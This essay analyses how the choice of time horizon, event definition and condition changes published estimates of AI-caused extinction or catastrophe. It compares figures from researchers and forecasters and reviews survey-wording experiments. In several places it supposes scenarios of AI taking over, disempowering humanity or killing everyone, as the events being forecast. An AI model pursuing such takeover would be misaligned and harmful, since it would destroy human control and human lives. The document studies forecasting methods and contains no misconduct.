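# How the Choice of Time Horizon Shapes AI Risk Analysis

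## Three ways to set the period of an AI risk estimate

An AI risk estimate is a judgement of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some serious harm, from a wave of cyberattacks to the death of everyone on Earth. Researchers, company executives, forecasters and government advisers publish such estimates, mostly as percentages. Each estimate covers a period, called its time horizon, which may be the next few years, a century, the years after some invention, or all of the future. Changing the period changes the claim, but readers tend to remember the percentage and forget the period.

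This happened to a widely read estimate in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts and opened with a line about AI destroying humans "this decade". A week later, Shendruk's newsletter article *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted Hubinger word for word, then a few lines later restated the figure as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030".

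The mistake is easy to make because "decade" can mean the 2020s or any ten years. Coxon used it in the first sense and Hubinger in the second, for the ten years to September 2036. Extinction is permanent, so anyone who puts more than 10% on it by 2030 must put at least as much on it by 2036. But a person could share Hubinger's view and still think the chance before 2030 is close to nil, because they expect that the systems that worry them will not exist yet. Even if the risk were spread evenly across the ten years, only about four tenths of it would fall before the end of 2030, so the newsletter's version implies more than twice as much risk by then as Hubinger's estimate does.

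A local news story also changed the claim. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) kept the ten years in the headline, but its summary line gave a 10% chance "in the future" and "without proper safeguards". The summary line dropped the end date and added a condition that Hubinger never attached to the figure.

### Event, period and condition

Readers can't interpret an estimate without knowing the event, the period in which it has to happen, and any condition that has to hold first. In Hubinger's post, the event is AI killing all humans, and the period is ten years from September 2026. The post sets no condition, so the estimate has to account for uncertainty about whether anyone will build sufficiently powerful AI in that time and whether anyone will find a way to make it safe.

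A *fixed-date estimate* gives the probability that something happens by a stated date, such as "by 2100" or "this century". "Within the next decade" also sets a fixed date, but readers can only work it out if they know when the author wrote the phrase. A *conditional estimate* gives the probability that something happens given that a stated event occurs, such as the building of a very capable AI. An *open-ended estimate* gives the probability that something ever happens. Estimates often combine these types. For example, "extinction within ten years of the first superintelligence" is conditional on superintelligence being built and sets a ten-year limit that starts when it is.

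In conversation, people call all of these p(doom), short for "probability of doom". King (2024) argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people should drop the term, partly because it is unclear which question it answers. King's list of possible meanings includes AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years, AI killing everyone within 80 to 200 years, and everyone dying shortly after the arrival of human-level or of superhuman AI. The probabilities could differ widely, and so could people's reasons for disagreeing about them.

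"Doom" is no clearer than the date. A commenter on the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* points out that the word can stand for an AI takeover, for human extinction from any cause, for extinction that follows a takeover, or for the loss of everything valuable. Some fixed terms help:

- *Extinction* means that no humans remain.
- An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out.
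- A *global catastrophe*, in the sense that large forecasting panels use, is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, so it can never be the more probable of the two. Global catastrophe overlaps only partly with both. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity in two years would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A world in which AI systems kept people alive but ran everything for other ends would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one.

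The condition in a conditional estimate is usually the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, or *superintelligence*, AI far beyond the most capable humans. Neither has a precise threshold, so two people can accept the same condition and then disagree about whether it has been met. A contributor to the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, an essay on AI forecasts, compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to whatever lies above it, and says both ideas are useful from a distance but "markedly less useful when you get close to them".

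METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task that an AI system can complete.

### Six published estimates side by side

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published one of the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future. A table in the book puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. Ord explained the figure in an interview that year with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. There is about a 50% chance, Ord said, that people create something more intelligent than humanity in the period, and if they do, about an 80% chance that humanity comes through in charge of its own future. That leaves a 20% chance of losing it:

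0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord's number is a fixed-date estimate with a conditional estimate inside it. Press coverage often misreports it as a chance of extinction. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," Ord told the interviewers, since an AI that went badly wrong might well keep people around as the most interesting thing within its reach.

Even this careful estimate leaves both its period and its event unclear. Ord moves between "the next 100 years" and "this century", which end twenty years apart. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) could not tell which failures "unaligned AI" includes. The term might cover only systems that do not try to follow their operators, or it might also include systems that try but make mistakes, or systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner. If Ord meant only the first kind, his total for AI should be higher than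 1 in 10.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a different kind of claim, with no date or percentage, in the central sentence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then everyone on Earth will die. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, and the policy magazine Lawfare both quote the sentence.

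More examples came out in the weeks around Hubinger's post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board.

| Who | Probability | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
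| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years, to September 2036 | None |
| Ord, 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years, to 2120 | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Stated as certain | Everyone on Earth dies | None | Someone builds superintelligence with roughly current techniques and understanding |
| Christiano, 2026 | "I expect", no number | Humanity permanently loses control of the AI | None | People build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" |
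| Hinton, as Axios reports it | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Amodei, 2025, as Axios reports it | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |

Hubinger and Ord disagree, although their estimates appear to match. Hubinger's event is narrower than Ord's and his period is a tenth as long. If AI kills all humans by 2036, that is also an existential catastrophe before 2120, so Hubinger's answer to Ord's question would have to be more than 10% (setting aside deliberate misuse, which Ord may or may not count). His post doesn't give enough information to work out how much more. An estimate for one period usually sets a limit in only one direction on the estimate for another.

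Yudkowsky and Soares's claim cannot be compared with Ord's 10%, only with the 20% used to calculate it, which is his chance of disaster *given* that smarter-than-human AI arrives. The gap between 20% and certainty is very wide, but part of it comes from the conditions. Ord's 80% chance of survival includes futures in which researchers find better methods before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares's wording excludes those futures. Christiano's condition is much closer to theirs, and the two rows are the best match in the table, but the events differ. Christiano expects a permanent loss of control and adds that in that case "most people could die", which is much weaker than saying that everyone will.

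The estimates in the last two rows can't be compared with any of the others. "Really, really badly" is too vague for two people to agree on whether it had happened. Hinton's event is clear enough and is the same as Hubinger's, but his estimate has no period, so we can't tell which of them is more worried. These blanks shouldn't be read as estimates of whether the event will *ever* happen, which would be a very long period, because someone who leaves out the date may have had ten or fifty years in mind.

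Specifying the period carefully may not be worthwhile if the estimates are only hunches, as Shendruk argues. Shendruk says that nobody has measured anything, that there is no record of past cases as there is for plane crashes, and that experts have no special knowledge to draw on. Shendruk also points to the spread of the estimates, in a table that ranges from Sam Altman's "more than 0%" to Yudkowsky's "more than 95%". The table omits the period for each estimate, so some of the spread may come from people answering different questions. But Shendruk also cites a 2022 forecasting exercise in which 169 people all estimated the chance of extinction through AI by 2100, and the answers in nearly every group still ranged from zero to about 75%. Stating the period therefore removes one source of confusion but does not resolve the underlying disagreement. Ord would concede much of this. He asks readers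 to treat his numbers as rough orders of magnitude, and told Wiblin and colleagues that a critic who said 2% would not be very far from him, nor have reason to act very differently.

### The case for a date

Only an estimate with an end date can be proved wrong just by waiting. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of some AI-caused disaster by the end of 2030, everybody will know on the first day of 2031 whether it happened, and over many such questions they will know whether the forecaster is any good. Dates also fit the way institutions work. Finance ministries plan around budget cycles and legislators around terms of office, so they can use an estimate for "by 2030" in ways they cannot use one for "eventually".

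The scoring advantage is smaller for extinction. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast, and a decade without extinction is only weak evidence against a 10% forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. A commenter on MichaelA's post argues that the events in Ord's table are too few, too unlikely and too far off to test anyone's calibration, so the best a critic can do is test the forecaster on other questions and hope that the skill carries over. Scoring still works for smaller harms and for the steps that would come before a large one.

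The weakness of a fixed end date is that it excludes a disaster that happens even one day later, though the date is often just a round number, such as 2030, 2100, or 2070 in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate. A date also combines two largely unrelated beliefs, how soon powerful AI will come and how dangerous it will be. A commenter on King's post describes people who think that today's language models will never lead to AGI, but that real AGI, when somebody invents it, will be hard to align. They would give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100, so a journalist who asked only about 2030 would record them as unworried.

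### The case for a condition

A conditional estimate separates those two beliefs. Suppose someone accepts Ord's 20% but thinks, after the progress since 2020, that smarter-than-human AI is almost sure to arrive this century. Their fixed-date estimate would be nearly 20%, double Ord's. It is higher because they think such a system is more likely to exist, not because they think it would be more dangerous, and a bare "20% by 2120" would hide that.

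Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this separation. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes easy calls from hard calls. They think the lethality of superintelligence is an easy call and its arrival date a hard one, which they decline to make. They compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also point to more recent forecasts. Users of the prediction site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later, and in 2033 the year after that. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical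 Olympiad by 2025, and an AI did so in July 2025. If dates move this much, there is a good argument for leaving them out of a claim that does not need them.

An estimate can also be conditional on what people do. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, Yudkowsky asks for "action-conditional doom", meaning the risk given each course of action governments might take. An unconditional figure includes an unstated guess about human behaviour. Ord's interview shows why that guess is difficult. The more obvious the danger, Ord observes, the more likely people are to refuse to switch the system on, which would lower the risk. But obvious danger did not stop people from building nuclear weapons, and if expert opinion ranges from 2% to 50%, the people who believe 2% are the ones who will go ahead. Two forecasters could agree on every technical point and still give different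 totals because they disagree about how people will behave.

Yudkowsky would rather people compare views on the minimum policy needed to prevent extinction. A commenter replies that this still requires a probability, because "prevent" could mean reducing the risk to 10%, to 1%, or to zero.

A conditional estimate lacks urgency. Somebody who expects superintelligence in three hundred years could fully accept Yudkowsky and Soares's claim and do nothing about it this year. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that we should act soon because nobody can predict when the breakthrough will come. That is a reasonable reply, but it depends on a belief about dates, namely that the breakthrough *might* be near. Nobody can score a conditional estimate until its condition comes true, and by then, if the pessimists are right, the score will be of no use. Much also depends on how the condition is worded. A company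 that builds superintelligence by some new method could say that the book's warning never applied to it, and the phrase "anything remotely like" leaves plenty of room to argue.

### The case for no limit

An open-ended estimate includes harms no matter how late they occur, which matters most for slow harms. Ord, as MichaelA quotes him, takes seriously the possibility that people will gradually hand over power to AI systems until they can no longer shape the future. This might take many decades and have no identifiable first day. An estimate that ends in 2035 would miss it entirely, and one that ends in 2100 might cover only half of it. When a loss can never be reversed, whether it ever happens is arguably the question people care about.

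Nobody can ever show that an open-ended estimate is too high, because there is always more time for the event to occur. Almost any steady risk also becomes a near certainty over a long enough period. Ord uses this arithmetic to show that the risk from natural threats such as asteroids must be small, because if humanity had faced a 1% risk of extinction every century, its chance of lasting the roughly 2,000 centuries it has lasted would be about 2 in a billion. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at about 1 in 6 this century. If that risk stayed the same for ten centuries, humanity would have about a 16% chance of avoiding one. Anyone who answers "will it ever happen?" with a figure well below 100% is therefore assuming that the danger eventually falls away, and much of the estimate depends on how and when they think it will.

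The way the period is set matters more for some kinds of AI disaster than for others. In one older picture of AI risk, a single system improves very fast and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and the outcome is decided within a few years of AGI. The discussion under King's post notes that if this is right, nearly all the risk falls in those years, so an estimate for that period will be about the same as one for all time. Researchers now worry about a much wider range of routes to catastrophe. Many of these are slower, and for them the two estimates can differ greatly.

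## Wording a survey question about time

Much of what people know about AI researchers' views on risk comes from surveys, and survey writers have to put the time period into words. The best evidence on how much the wording matters comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues took part, about 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, October 2025) reports the results.

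The respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and the dates they gave in 2023 are now old. The survey is still useful because it was also an experiment, in which Grace and colleagues gave different versions of the same question to randomly chosen groups. Random groups of this size should hold much the same views on average, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the wording.

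### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In one question, respondents estimated when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would be feasible. In the survey, HLMI means that machines, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents got the *fixed-years* wording and estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got the *fixed-probabilities* wording and estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

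The two wordings ask about the same belief. A fixed-years question gives a year and asks for the probability that HLMI will have arrived by then, while a fixed-probabilities question gives a probability and asks how many years it will take to reach it. Someone who thinks in 2023 that there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2043 should answer "50%" when asked about 2043 and "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance.

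To compare the groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a complete curve from a standard family, the gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. They then averaged the curves year by year and found the year in which the average passed 50%. This was 2057 for the fixed-years group, 34 years away, and 2040 for the fixed-probabilities group, 17 years away. The published headline date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

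Curve-fitting does not seem to explain the gap. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some very bad fits, including a respondent who gave 90% at 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the overall result hardly changed. The gap also appears in the raw answers. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance of HLMI at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median answer was 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

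Other surveys have found the same thing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey in the series, found an effect of wording in all its prediction questions and in the pilot studies before them, and the 2022 survey found it again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 with a somewhat easier definition of HLMI. The fixed-probabilities wording made respondents' timelines 57% shorter. When Zhang and colleagues tested which features of the respondents and the survey predicted a person's date, only the wording was significant.

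One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities question, which asks people to name the year in which HLMI becomes 50% likely, leads them to assume that it will arrive and only choose a date. Asking how likely HLMI is within 20 years makes it easier to doubt that it will arrive. This is a guess, and it doesn't tell us which answer is better. In the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they do not know whether one wording is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

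The wording effect also changes estimates of risk. Suppose an analyst thinks that HLMI, if it arrives, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe straight away, and uses the survey to estimate when it will arrive. The median fixed-probabilities answer gives a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, so the risk over that period is 5%. The median fixed-years answer gives a 30% chance, so the risk is 3%, even though the analyst's opinion about the danger is the same.

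Neither version gives much information about whether HLMI will *ever* arrive. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, even for a respondent who thinks HLMI may be impossible. In the 2023 survey, answers of "never" were counted as 100 million years.

### Adding a hundred-year limit

The 2023 survey also varied the time period in a question about catastrophe. Respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to an existential catastrophe as defined above. One group's question had no time limit, and another's added "within the next 100 years". A third group's question had no time limit but narrowed the cause to human inability to control advanced AI. Nearly all the respondents had answered an earlier question that asked them to assume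 HLMI exists.

| Wording | People | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes it, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| If HLMI exists, its long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

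Cutting the period from all of the future to a single century lowered the mean by less than two points and left the median unchanged. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger falls within a hundred years, because either AI destroys us fairly soon or people learn to live with it. Or they may have chosen a number to match their general level of worry and paid little attention to the period.

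Respondents' own forecasts offer a rough test of whether they read the question carefully. The survey's combined curve for HLMI, as Adamczewski reports it, reaches 80% in 2110. If the danger comes from HLMI, arrives with it, and is equally great whenever HLMI arrives, then a little over 80% of the total risk should fall within the 100 years ending in 2123. That would give a mean of about 13%, close to the actual 14.4%, so the answers are consistent with careful reading.

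But the survey also asked some respondents when all human *occupations* would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. By that forecast, only about half the risk would fall within the century, and the mean should have been about 8%. This doesn't refute the careful reading, since AI might cause a catastrophe long before it can do every job, but the reading does depend on which of the two forecasts reflects what respondents really believed.

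The 1.8-point gap between the two means could also easily be due to chance, because individual answers varied so much that the difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, which is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that some respondents did notice the time limit.

The question about losing control is a reason not to rely on that too heavily. Catastrophe through loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than AI catastrophe overall. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave a mean three points higher and a median twice as high. Naming a vivid cause apparently changed people's estimates more than a hundred-year limit did, and raised them when logically it shouldn't have.

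I don't think this evidence can settle the matter. A century and the whole future are too similar for people who expect HLMI within a few decades, and each respondent saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to compare the two. A version that asked about the next ten years would have been a much better test, because people who took the period seriously should have given far lower numbers, while people who ignored it would still have answered 5%.

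AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that if the chance is 5% within a hundred years, it must be at least 5% for all time, so the typical researcher puts the eventual risk at 5% or more. This conclusion holds even if some respondents ignored the time limit, because they were in effect answering the open-ended question. The claim that AI researchers see a 5% risk *this century* is weaker, because it rests on the 655 people who were given the time limit and assumes they noticed it.

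### Assuming that HLMI exists

The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". They gave the worst category a mean of 9%, well below the 16.2% for the question with no assumption and no time limit.

A conditional estimate should normally be the higher of the two, as with Ord's 20% if smarter-than-human AI arrives and 10% overall. The total risk is made up of two parts:

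P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe if no HLMI)

Suppose the chance that HLMI ever arrives is 90%. To get a total of 16.2% from a conditional risk of 9%, the remaining term has to make up the difference:

0.162 = 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.81

AI that never reached human level would then have an 81% chance of wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity. Hardly anyone believes that, so the two questions must have measured different things, and there are several possible explanations for the difference.

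The questions don't cover quite the same events. The extinction questions include "permanent and severe disempowerment", but someone dividing probability among the conditional question's five categories might put a comfortable world run by machines under "on balance bad", or even under "good". The conditional question also asks about the *overall* impact, which invites people to weigh benefits against harms. Its five categories require respondents to leave room for good outcomes, while the extinction questions ask only about extinction or disempowerment. The order may have mattered too, since the extinction questions came at the end of the survey, after respondents had seen a good deal of other material about AI.

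Both medians are 5%, so the unexplained difference is mostly in the high answers. Fewer people gave very large numbers when they had to split 100% among the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues used a similar five-way question in 2019 and got a median of only 2% for "extremely bad". Subtracting or dividing these figures is not a sound way to work out what researchers think about the chance of HLMI.

The conditional question also doesn't specify a period. "In the long run" could mean ten years after HLMI or a thousand. Answers to two other questions in the survey show how much this could matter. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. For a dramatic speedup in technological progress, the medians were 20% and 80%. The two-year medians were the same in the 2016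 and 2022 surveys, and the thirty-year medians were almost the same.

Many people who worry about extinction believe the main danger comes from systems far beyond human ability. If they are right, an estimate of the risk "within two years of HLMI" would leave out most of that danger. A question that begins "if HLMI is built" therefore needs an end date, just as a question about the risk "by 2050" does.

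These answers also show that AI researchers' responses can change a lot with the period they are asked about. But two years and thirty years contrast more than a century and forever do. Nearly the same number of people answered for each period (298 and 297 for technological progress in 2023), so the same people apparently saw both and could hardly have missed the difference.

### Small numbers and short periods

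All these comparisons asked for answers as percentages. Changing the answer format can matter far more than changing the period. In 2023 Karger and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, for the same event and period.

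Karger and colleagues changed both the examples and the format, so we can't tell which change caused the result. Both could have contributed, since the lightning figure gives people something to compare extinction with, and the "1 in X" format encourages very large values of X. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers often judge the risk by the size of the second number, and so think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500.

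It is unclear how much this undermines the survey of AI researchers. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute expects a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had views on the subject. AI Impacts replies that someone who really means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would write 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. These are fair points, but they don't replace running the experiment on AI researchers.

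The problem gets worse as the period gets shorter. A steady risk of 10% per century is about 0.1% in any one year. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has to answer 0%, which denies the risk, or 1%, which overstates it tenfold.

Psychologists studied a related problem in the 1970s, when Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) looked at why so few American drivers wore seat belts. The chance of dying on any one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, which is easy to ignore. Over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips, it came to about 1 in 100, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 1 in 3. People who saw the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than those who saw the single-trip figures, although both described the same risk. A small yearly risk from AI may likewise seem negligible to people who would be alarmed by the same risk stated over a century.

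### What to do about it

Survey writers can't remove these effects, but they can make them visible. Giving some respondents fixed years and others fixed probabilities takes no extra resources, and other surveys have adopted the method. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, uses both wordings to ask when AI systems might have subjective experiences. For questions about catastrophe, each person should answer for several periods, at least one of them short. The next section covers panels that do this.

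The periods should also match across questions. The HLMI question uses 40 years where the survey's other milestone questions use 50, because of a mistake in 2016 that later surveys kept for consistency. As a result, the raw long-range answers for tasks aren't directly comparable with those for occupations. For risks below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests using frequencies instead of percentages, and recommends giving a number in more than one format. Keeping the second number constant, as in "1 in 1,000" and "20 in 1,000", avoids confusion about which risk is larger.

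Adamczewski would combine the results from the different wordings, because readers who get two results will pick the one they like. Of seven academic articles that cited the survey's dates for full automation, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the later one, for occupations. Adamczewski's combined summary is that full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, which at least shows a range. But a combined figure hides the effect of the wording. A reader who sees only "2047" can't tell that one half of the sample pointed to 2040 and the other half to 2057. It seems better to print both results, followed by the combined figure.

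A harsher view is that the answers aren't worth reporting. The forum post *Is it so much to ask* takes the size of the wording effects as a sign that the experts "aren't thinking carefully". That may be true of many of them, and it is a good reason not to plan around any single year. But comparisons within one wording can still be informative. In 2022 the combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away. A year later, even the wording that produced later dates put it 34 years away, so researchers expected HLMI sooner under either wording.

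Such comparisons only work if the question stays the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that adapted the extinction question that has no time limit. Before the event, the audience gave a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the question added a remark about AI development going "unimpeded", and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number. More than two years of AI progress had also passed between the surveys. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from any one of these.

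A newer round of the expert survey would better show how opinion has changed. AI Impacts ran one in 2024, but its FAQ, written after the 2023 results appeared in the journal, still lists the new results as "coming soon".

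## Asking the same forecasters about several dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the lightning-strike experiment, has also run three studies in which the same people gave estimates for several periods. This avoids a weakness of the AI Impacts survey, which asked different people about the two periods. A person who has just written 0.01% for 2030 has to decide how much to add for 2050.

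### AI and nuclear weapons in the 2022 tournament

The first of the three, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI or other risks. They discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for good ones. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts for three dates. Participants stopped updating on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the figures are useful for seeing how estimates change with the period, but not as a guide to current views.

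| Event | Whose median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Global catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
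| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

"Extinction" here includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

Whether the superforecasters consider AI or nuclear weapons more likely to wipe out humanity depends on the date. Their median probability of extinction by 2030 is ten times as high for nuclear weapons as for AI. By 2050, it is three times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, and by 2100 about five times. For a global catastrophe, in which a tenth of humanity dies, nuclear weapons are the more likely cause at every date, but the gap shrinks. The median is 50 times as high for nuclear weapons as for AI by 2030, and a little under twice as high by 2100.

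The AI figures start so low because the danger comes from systems that did not exist in 2022. Thousands of nuclear warheads did exist, so nuclear risk began building up at once. The superforecasters' nuclear catastrophe figure for 2030 is about an eighth of their figure for 2100, roughly in line with the tenth of the period that will have passed. For AI catastrophe, the fraction is about one two-hundredth. The AI figure exceeds the nuclear one only for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. For 2100, the nuclear catastrophe figure is 54 times the nuclear extinction figure, while the same ratio for AI is less than 6.

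I wouldn't rely much on the reversal. The 2030 comparison is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and I doubt anyone can tell such small chances apart. A sceptic in the institute's next study admitted to "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes". The 2100 comparison is weak too. The sixteen superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, only slightly above the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave for nuclear weapons.

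Forecasters may also give the most money to a risk they don't consider the most likely. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe was more likely at every date. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. When dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk by the end of the tournament.

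The Forecasting Research Institute based rewards for 2030 forecasts on what happens, but for later dates it paid people for predicting what the other participants would say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They think this is consistent with people seeking evidence for their own side when events are unlikely to embarrass them. But people who sincerely expect AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would produce the same pattern. Better evidence for the first explanation is that the worried participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The participants' short-range record doesn't settle which group to trust, since the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion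 Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Whether the two groups disagreed more about the long run depends on whether we measure the difference between their forecasts or the ratio. On AI catastrophe, the gap between their medians grew from a third of a percentage point for 2030 to nearly ten points for 2100, but the higher median fell from 35 times the lower one to less than 6 times.

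### Assuming AGI, then adding a century

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that AGI has arisen by 2070. AGI here means AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to transform the world as much as that would. Hadshar presents these answers alongside the forecasts the same people made in the tournament.

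| Extinction estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arises by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arises by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The assumption seems to raise the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold and triple the experts'. If so, the superforecasters' low figure came partly from doubt that AGI would arrive in time. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' figures could put the chance of AGI by 2070 no higher than 22.5%, because with any higher chance, the futures with AGI would alone contribute more than the overall estimate of 0.225%.

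The problem with this reading is that the tournament asked about extinction *caused by AI*, while the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives a median of 6% for experts in all fields. These match the two figures in the middle row. If participants took the question literally, the assumption of AGI might not have changed their estimates, and the whole increase could come from including pandemics, nuclear war and every other cause. Hadshar treats the answers as estimates of AI risk, and participants may well have understood the question that way, but we can't confirm that from the numbers.

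Comparing forecasts for 2100 and 2200 avoids this problem because only the date changes. The superforecasters' median tripled, while the experts' rose by a sixth. This is the best evidence in the three studies of how a longer period alone affects forecasts. It suggests that the experts expect most of the risk that follows AGI to come within a few decades, while the superforecasters expect about two thirds of it to come between 2100 and 2200. Comparing the groups only at 2100 therefore leaves out most of the risk that the superforecasters expect, but little of what the experts expect.

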